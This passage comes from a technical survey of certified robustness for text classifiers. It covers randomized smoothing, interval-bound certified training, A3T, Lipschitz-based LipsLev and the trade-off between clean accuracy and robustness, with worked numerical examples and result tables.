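Much of adversarial training may therefore go toward fixing errors that barely affect a smoothing certificate. It would help if training on the attacked texts also made the network label more random copies correctly, but it could hurt if it made the network less accurate on the kinds of text that usually appear in the vote.

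SAFER works with any classifier, so a developer can put an existing attack-trained network inside a vote. But SAFER's random copies of a text may change far more words than the attacks did in training. Ye and colleagues note that a network trained in the standard way can serve as the base, but that training on random copies improves the result.

The experiments with SAFER, Text-CRS and CERT-ED all trained the smoothed models on random noise, so they provide no evidence that training on adversarially chosen texts would work better. Ye and colleagues cite 2019 work on adversarially trained smoothed classifiers for images, where the noise is continuous. That work makes combining adversarial training with smoothing plausible for text, but it doesn't show how well the combination would work with discrete word swaps.

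CISS shows that random noise is not always enough. Its training adds a penalty when IBP's bound on the vector's movement is too large for the vote to tolerate. In a quicker test with fewer noisy copies and lower confidence, raising the penalty's weight from 0.25 to 4 increased certified accuracy on IMDB from 48.13% to 75.25%. This improvement came from training on a verifier's bound rather than on texts found by an attack.

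### Applying the vote to large language models

The smoothed text models in these comparisons, published from 2020 to 2024, are no larger than BERT or RoBERTa, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how a current large language model would perform in a vote. The mathematics does not depend on the network's size or require access to its weights, so a developer could apply it to a large model that chooses from a fixed set of labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe" for content moderation.

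The vote would take a lot of computation. SAFER's method would run the model on 5,000 copies of each text, which is about 1.2 million words for a 231-word text, the average length in CERT-ED's IMDB tests. Deleting 90% of the words would reduce this to about 116,000, but the model would have to classify each copy from about 23 words. If a developer cannot retrain the model on such fragments, it may label too few of them correctly for the correct label to win the vote by a large enough margin.

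Open-ended answers are also hard to count in a vote, because two answers with the same meaning rarely have identical wording. A developer would first have to sort the answers into categories, such as refusing and complying. The certificate would then cover only the category, and any mistake by the sorting program would affect the vote.

The number of certified edits also limits protection against hostile prompts. At a deletion rate of 95%, CERT-ED can certify at most 13 edits, even with a unanimous vote, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds a 20-word sentence. At 99%, the limit rises to 68 edits, but each copy keeps only one word in a hundred. On the short AG News stories, clean accuracy at that rate was 25.05%, about the same as guessing among the four categories.

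## What kind of training makes a text model certifiable, and what does it cost?

Smoothing certifies the voting classifier but not the network inside it. To certify the network itself with a fast verifier such as IBP, developers usually have to train it for that purpose. Certified training does this by making the verifier's bound part of the loss.

### Training on the worst-case logits

Certified training takes the lowest logit that IBP's limits allow for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and computes the cross-entropy loss from these. No permitted text can have a higher loss. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum:

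(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. In an earlier example, the correct class had a logit between 2 and 8 and its rival had one between −1 and 5, although the true margin was always 3. If the logits for the original text are 5 and 2, the ordinary loss is 0.05. The worst-case logits within these bounds are 2 and 5, which give a loss of 3.05. With κ = 0.8, the weighted sum is 2.45, and nearly all of it comes from the worst-case loss.

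### Widening the intervals gradually

The intervals of an untrained network can be so wide that the worst-case loss is hard to reduce. Jia and colleagues therefore start with narrow intervals around the original words and widen them during training. If a coordinate of the original word's embedding is φ and the substitutes give it limits l and u, the limits used in training are

φ − ε(φ − l) and φ + ε(u − φ)

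When ε is 0, training is ordinary, and when ε is 1, the interval has its full width. For a coordinate of 0.2 with limits of −0.6 and 1.0, an ε of 0.25 gives an interval from 0.0 to 0.4. Jia and colleagues raise ε steadily from 0 to 1 while raising κ from 0 to its maximum, then continue training at the final values.

Training with full-width intervals from the start lowered the convolutional film-review classifier's certified accuracy by 5 points. Keeping the weight κ constant did no harm and may have helped, so widening the intervals gradually mattered more than changing κ gradually.

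### Where the box is drawn

In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues tested the extra layer that transforms each word's embedding before IBP computes a box around the permitted words. Without this layer, they could certify the convolutional classifier on at most 52.2% of the development reviews, which they had set aside for choosing settings. The full method certified 74.2% of the test reviews.

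Certified accuracy also stayed at or below 52.2% when they kept the layer but drew the box before it. The box's position doesn't affect which functions the network can compute, so the difference came from the bounds. A box drawn before the layer surrounds fixed pretrained vectors, so training cannot change its shape.

### The cost in accuracy and time

Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional classifier on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words classifier on SNLI. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

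The IMDB classifier also fitted its training data poorly. It correctly classified only 86% of the unchanged training reviews, while the ordinary classifier correctly classified 89% of unseen test reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not solve the problem. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might solve it.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from training for more robustness than the tests required. During training, the attacker could use every listed neighbour of a word, including those that the language model ruled out at test time. Developers can choose a smaller κ to preserve more clean accuracy, but this gives up some robustness.

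### A3T: searching some changes and enclosing others

IBP's box suits substitutions, but a deletion or insertion shifts all the later characters. Zhang and colleagues designed A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training) to handle these two kinds of change differently, by searching for damaging edits of some types and using IBP to enclose the rest.

| Level | Searched | Enclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Swapping two adjacent characters, deleting a character, inserting a neighbouring key | Replacing a character with a neighbouring key |
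| Words | Deleting a stop word, duplicating a word | Replacing a word with a synonym |

Suppose an attacker may delete one letter and mistype another in "good film". A3T might first find that "god film" gives a high loss. It then encloses all the permitted typos of "god film" in a region and trains on the worst-case loss there. It builds this region with the stretched simplex that Huang and colleagues used, followed by ordinary intervals.

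The resulting loss may be higher than the true worst case, because enclosing typos can overestimate their effect, or lower, because the search can miss a more damaging deletion. A3T therefore doesn't provide certificates by itself, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated it by checking every permitted text.

In the news experiments, an attacker could make up to two edits of each type. The last five columns of the table give the results for each kind of training.

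| Permitted edits | Accuracy | Ordinary | Random augmentation | HotFlip | A3T, HotFlip search | A3T, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent swaps and typos | Clean | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| | Under HotFlip | 71.5% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| | Robust | 60.1% | 68.2% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Deletions and typos | Clean | 87.5% | 87.4% | 85.8% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
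| | Under HotFlip | 79.0% | 81.3% | 84.9% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| | Robust | 62.5% | 69.4% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| Insertions and typos | Clean | 87.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 87.4% | 87.9% |
| | Under HotFlip | 79.1% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| | Robust | 59.0% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

HotFlip training alone produced most of the improvement. It raised robust accuracy by 20.2 to 24.8 points over ordinary training, and A3T with exhaustive search added another 1.9 to 3.9 points. Neither method lowered clean accuracy much. The test was fairly easy, because the attacker could change only the first 30 or 35 characters of each story. Zhang and colleagues needed this restriction to keep exhaustive checking feasible.

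A3T helped more on film reviews. For character-level classifiers with one edit of each type, robust accuracy was 44.8% to 55.2% after exhaustive-search A3T, compared with 33.4% to 38.0% after HotFlip training. A3T with a HotFlip search was less reliable, and on deletions and typos it did worse than plain HotFlip training, at 32.9% compared with 38.0%. Across all nine tests on news and reviews, exhaustive-search A3T was on average 7.8 points more robust than HotFlip training. The paper reports 6.7, apparently because a gain is printed in one table as 15.7 points when the table's figures give 25.7.

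Adjacent swaps do not change a text's length, so Zhang and colleagues could also train a film-review classifier with both swaps and typos inside the enclosure.

| Training, film reviews by character | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 71.4% | 34.8% |
| Everything enclosed | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| A3T with exhaustive search | 70.2% | 48.7% |

Enclosing everything lowered clean accuracy by 11.4 points more than A3T did and gave slightly less robustness. Robustness therefore did not require that extra loss, which probably came from training against a region much larger than the set of real texts. On the news stories, however, enclosing everything gave 86.9% robust accuracy, about the same as A3T.

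A3T's enclosure works only for networks whose first layer is affine, so it does not work for LSTMs. Developers must also choose by hand which edits to search, and exhaustive search becomes too slow when those edits can produce many texts.

### Mixing attack and bound losses

Later work on images also combines attacks with bounds, but differently. SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced in 2023, first runs an attack to find a damaging image, then applies IBP to a small box around that image instead of the whole permitted region. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the resulting loss as unsound because the small box leaves out permitted images that might have a higher loss. Any certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

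De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple mixture has a similar effect. Their MTL-IBP loss is

α × worst-case loss from IBP + (1 − α) × loss on the attacked input

The CC-IBP loss mixes the attack margin with IBP's lower limit on the margin, giving the IBP limit weight α, and then computes the loss from the result. Suppose there are two classes, the attacked input has a margin of 0.8, and IBP's lower limit is −3. The attack loss is 0.37 and the IBP loss is 3.05. With α = 0.25, MTL-IBP mixes these losses to give 0.25 × 3.05 + 0.75 × 0.37 = 1.04. CC-IBP gives a mixed margin of 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 0.8 = −0.15 and a loss of 0.77.

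In both, α controls how much the bound matters. With α = 0, only the attack loss remains, so training becomes ordinary adversarial training. Kaulen and colleagues excluded values of α near 0 from their search because the resulting models have high clean accuracy but extremely low certified accuracy.

One comparison covered a range of trade-offs for each method instead of a single setting. SABR was generally better when clean accuracy mattered more, while MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Better tuning also improved most methods, and recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially when the attacker could make larger changes.

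It is unclear how well these losses would work on text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) cite SABR and De Palma and colleagues' work only as image methods. MTL-IBP would be the easiest to adapt, because HotFlip or best-first search could supply the attack loss and Jia and colleagues' bounds could supply the other term. SABR fits text less naturally because a small box around a word's embedding may contain no other permitted word, whereas a small box around an image contains many permitted images. Training on such boxes might still keep the network's intervals narrow, but whether that helps with real substitutions would need to be tested.

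### Why tighter bounds can train worse models

On images, training with linear relaxation has often produced networks with lower certified accuracy than training with IBP, even though linear relaxation usually gives tighter bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues identified two likely causes besides tightness. The training loss may jump when the weights change slightly, and it may depend on the weights in a complicated way. Both make it harder for gradient descent to find good weights.

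A single hidden unit is enough to produce a jump. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

max(0, x + b) + 0.5

where b is a weight that training can change. The unit's input ranges from b − 1 to b + 1. A common rule for linear relaxation uses the lower line with slope 1 when the upper limit is larger in size than the lower one, and the line with slope 0 otherwise.

| b | Input limits | Lower line | Lower limit on the margin |
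|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −1.01 to 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 to 1.01 | x + b | −0.49 |

A tiny change in b therefore lowers the limit by almost 1, and the gradient does not reflect this drop. IBP's lower limit is 0.5 in both cases. IBP's bounds always change continuously with the weights, because the method only adds, multiplies and applies continuous activation functions.

CROWN-IBP, another method for images, compromises by computing the hidden layers' intervals with IBP and bounding the output with linear relaxation. During training, it gradually switches to IBP alone.

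Balauca, Müller and colleagues replied in 2024 that tight bounds can train good networks if the optimisation changes. Their method, Gaussian loss smoothing, averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the example above, averaging over values of b around zero turns the sudden jump into a slope that training can follow. With smoothing, tighter relaxations outperformed standard methods in many tests on the same network architectures. One version needs no gradients but takes a lot of computation, and a faster version uses gradients.

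IBP nevertheless remains the usual choice. Kaulen and colleagues write in 2026 that IBP-based training currently gives the best results, even though its bounds are fairly loose. All this evidence comes from images, and the balance could be different for text. In Jia and colleagues' second experiment, a tighter box around the words helped a great deal when the rest of the training stayed the same.

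### Training the embeddings to shrink the box

In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the embeddings to make the boxes smaller. For each word, their method finds the largest difference between the word and any of its synonyms in each coordinate, then adds these differences. If a word is at (0, 0) and its synonyms are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. Training reduces this sum for every word.

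If training did nothing else, it could pull all the words together, since chains of synonyms connect even "good" and "bad". The loss therefore also pushes each word away from randomly chosen words that are not its synonyms, until they are a distance α apart:

size of the synonym box − average of min(distance to another word, α) + α

When Wang, Yang and colleagues set α too low, the embeddings lost information and clean accuracy fell, but setting it too high made the boxes grow and certified accuracy fall.

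They trained a convolutional network with these embeddings, either normally or with IBP. The table gives certified accuracy when every word may change to a listed synonym.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| Robust embeddings, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| Robust embeddings and IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

Tighter bounds probably explain only part of the 8-point gain on IMDB, because accuracy under the genetic attack also rose, from 74.9% to 86.1% on a sample of 1,000 reviews.

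The combined method also loses less clean accuracy than Jia and colleagues' results might suggest. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the network must classify at least 84.78% of the unchanged IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 81% for Jia and colleagues' classifier. The networks and vocabularies differ, so the embeddings may not account for the whole difference. The combined method also needed half as many epochs as IBP training, and took about half an hour on one graphics card for IMDB.

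The middle row of the table shows that ordinary training can produce a certifiable model if it starts from suitable embeddings and stops early. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the rest of that network for only one epoch. With more ordinary training, certified accuracy declined even though the embeddings stayed fixed, because nothing in the loss kept the intervals narrow in the later layers.

They also tested the methods when the defender knew only some of the attacker's synonyms. Training used between 10% and 70% of each word's list, while certification used the whole list. As the known share shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly for IBP training but stayed fairly stable for robust embeddings followed by ordinary training. The result for robust embeddings partly addresses the objection that defenders rarely know an attacker's synonym list, although the certificate still covers only listed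 words.

Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, when combined with IBP, does not extend to BERT.

### Limiting the effect of each edit

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, certifies a text without a list of permitted substitutions. It covers replacing, inserting or deleting any character, and measures the size of a change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of these edits needed to turn one text into another.

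The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number G such that one edit can change the margin by at most G. A text with margin m is then safe against

⌊m / G⌋

edits, rounded down. If G is 3 and the margin is 7.5, the certificate covers two edits. The same network pass that makes the prediction also supplies the margin, so certification takes almost no extra time.

To find G, LipsLev multiplies a separate limit for each layer:

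- For the embeddings, the limit is the greatest length of any character's vector or the greatest distance between two of them, whichever is larger. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a replacement changes one vector into another.
- For a convolutional layer, the limit adds up the sizes of the weight matrices at each position in the filter, because a character affects every window that contains it.
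- For the final layer, the limit is the size of the difference between the weights for the two classes.

Hidden layers produce sequences of real-valued vectors, so the ordinary Levenshtein distance does not apply to them. LipsLev uses an extension called the ERP distance, which measures how much vectors change as well as how many appear or disappear.

An ordinary network has a very large G. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's limit throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1. The table gives results for the best version of LipsLev on each dataset, and for IBP and exhaustive checking on the same networks.

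| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1 edit | IBP-certified, 1 edit | LipsLev-certified, 1 edit | LipsLev-certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per news story on AG News, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive checking. It was also the only one of these verifiers that could handle two edits. But its bound gap is still large on most of the datasets, even though training enforced the same limits the verifier uses.

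The method works best on long texts whose class does not depend on a few characters. The Fake-News results in the table come from only 50 articles. On a larger set of 1,000, one version of the method certified 88.93% against one edit, 24.13% against five and 4.27% against ten.

The constraint sharply lowers clean accuracy on short reviews. On SST-2 validation sentences, networks without the constraint had a clean accuracy of 86.1% to 89.0%, but LipsLev could certify none of their predictions. With the constraint, clean accuracy was 62.8% to 66.6% and certified accuracy was 7.2% to 10.7%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 55.7% on these sentences, so the constrained networks had learned fairly little.

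Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on G to the loss instead of fixing its value. A weak penalty kept most of the clean accuracy but gave no certified accuracy. In one version, a strong penalty gave 56.2% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, because the network's output had become almost constant. Adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

### Work since then

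*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a July 2026 review of Lipschitz methods, uses LipsLev to explain how such certificates work for language. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial, still describes LipsLev as a first step for text.

Other recent methods give guarantees about changes to the continuous vectors that represent a text, rather than edits to the text itself. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces a transformer with a provable limit on its sensitivity to such changes, which could remove one obstacle to a transformer version of LipsLev. A certificate for typos would also need to bound how much an edit changes the vectors, which is harder because one typo can alter how a modern model's tokenizer divides a word into pieces. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing mistakes in transformers, gives a certified radius around a hidden representation.

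Another approach limits how quickly a network's output can change as embeddings move. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduced the Growth Bound Matrix, whose entries bound the slope of each output with respect to each input coordinate. Training penalises large entries. Bouri and colleagues add a penalty on the second derivatives, or how quickly the slopes change. They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset with LSTMs or convolutional networks, about 23.4% better than the earlier method.

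Their formula does not by itself explain this improvement. Let Mⱼ be a limit on the slope for coordinate j throughout the permitted region, and let δⱼ be the change in that coordinate. If the region contains the straight line between the original and altered inputs, the output can change by at most

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ|

Bouri and colleagues' bound adds a term for the second derivatives to this sum. The extra term is never negative, so it makes the bound looser. If their certificates use this formula, any improvement must come from how the second penalty changes the network during training.

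### Does the guarantee justify the lost accuracy?

Critics can argue that certified training makes a network easier to verify by removing capacity it could have used to classify texts. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Even after Jia and colleagues enlarged their network, it could not fit its training data, and IBP training on images systematically switches hidden units off. In the extreme case, the penalised SST-2 network is useless as a classifier, although its 55.7% certified accuracy is far higher than LipsLev's usual result on the same sentences. Certified accuracy is therefore meaningful only alongside clean accuracy.

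But some of the capacity that certified training removes is not useful, because it supports predictions that a permitted substitution can overturn. On IMDB, the IBP-trained convolutional classifier is robust on at least 74.2% of reviews, compared with at most 7.9% for the ordinarily trained one.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the texts and always finds an error if one exists. If certified training lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises robust accuracy by r points, it gives more correct answers overall when

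q > c / (c + r)

The table applies this to the convolutional classifiers of Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues.

| Task | IBP training compared with | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Share of texts attacked at which IBP training breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | HotFlip training | 4.8 points | 47.3 points | 9% |
| AG News, 2 typos | HotFlip training | 2.9 points | 5.5 points | 35% |
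| SST, 3 synonyms | HotFlip training | 3.3 points | 1.9 points | 63% |
| IMDB, unlimited synonyms | Ordinary training | 8 points | at least 66.3 points | at most 11% |

For typos in short reviews, IBP training is the better choice even if attacks are fairly rare. For synonyms in the same reviews, HotFlip training gives more correct answers unless most texts are attacked, so a developer would need another reason to choose IBP training, such as a need for proofs. The IMDB row compares IBP training with ordinary training because Jia and colleagues did not test adversarial training, which might have provided much of the same robustness.

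Certified training can lose less clean accuracy than adversarial training. In Zhang and colleagues' test with two synonym swaps on IMDB, the ARC-trained LSTM had 3.5 points more clean accuracy than the ASCC-trained one. The ASCC model was more robust by 2.6 points, so by the same calculation it would classify more reviews correctly only if attacks affected more than about 57% of them.
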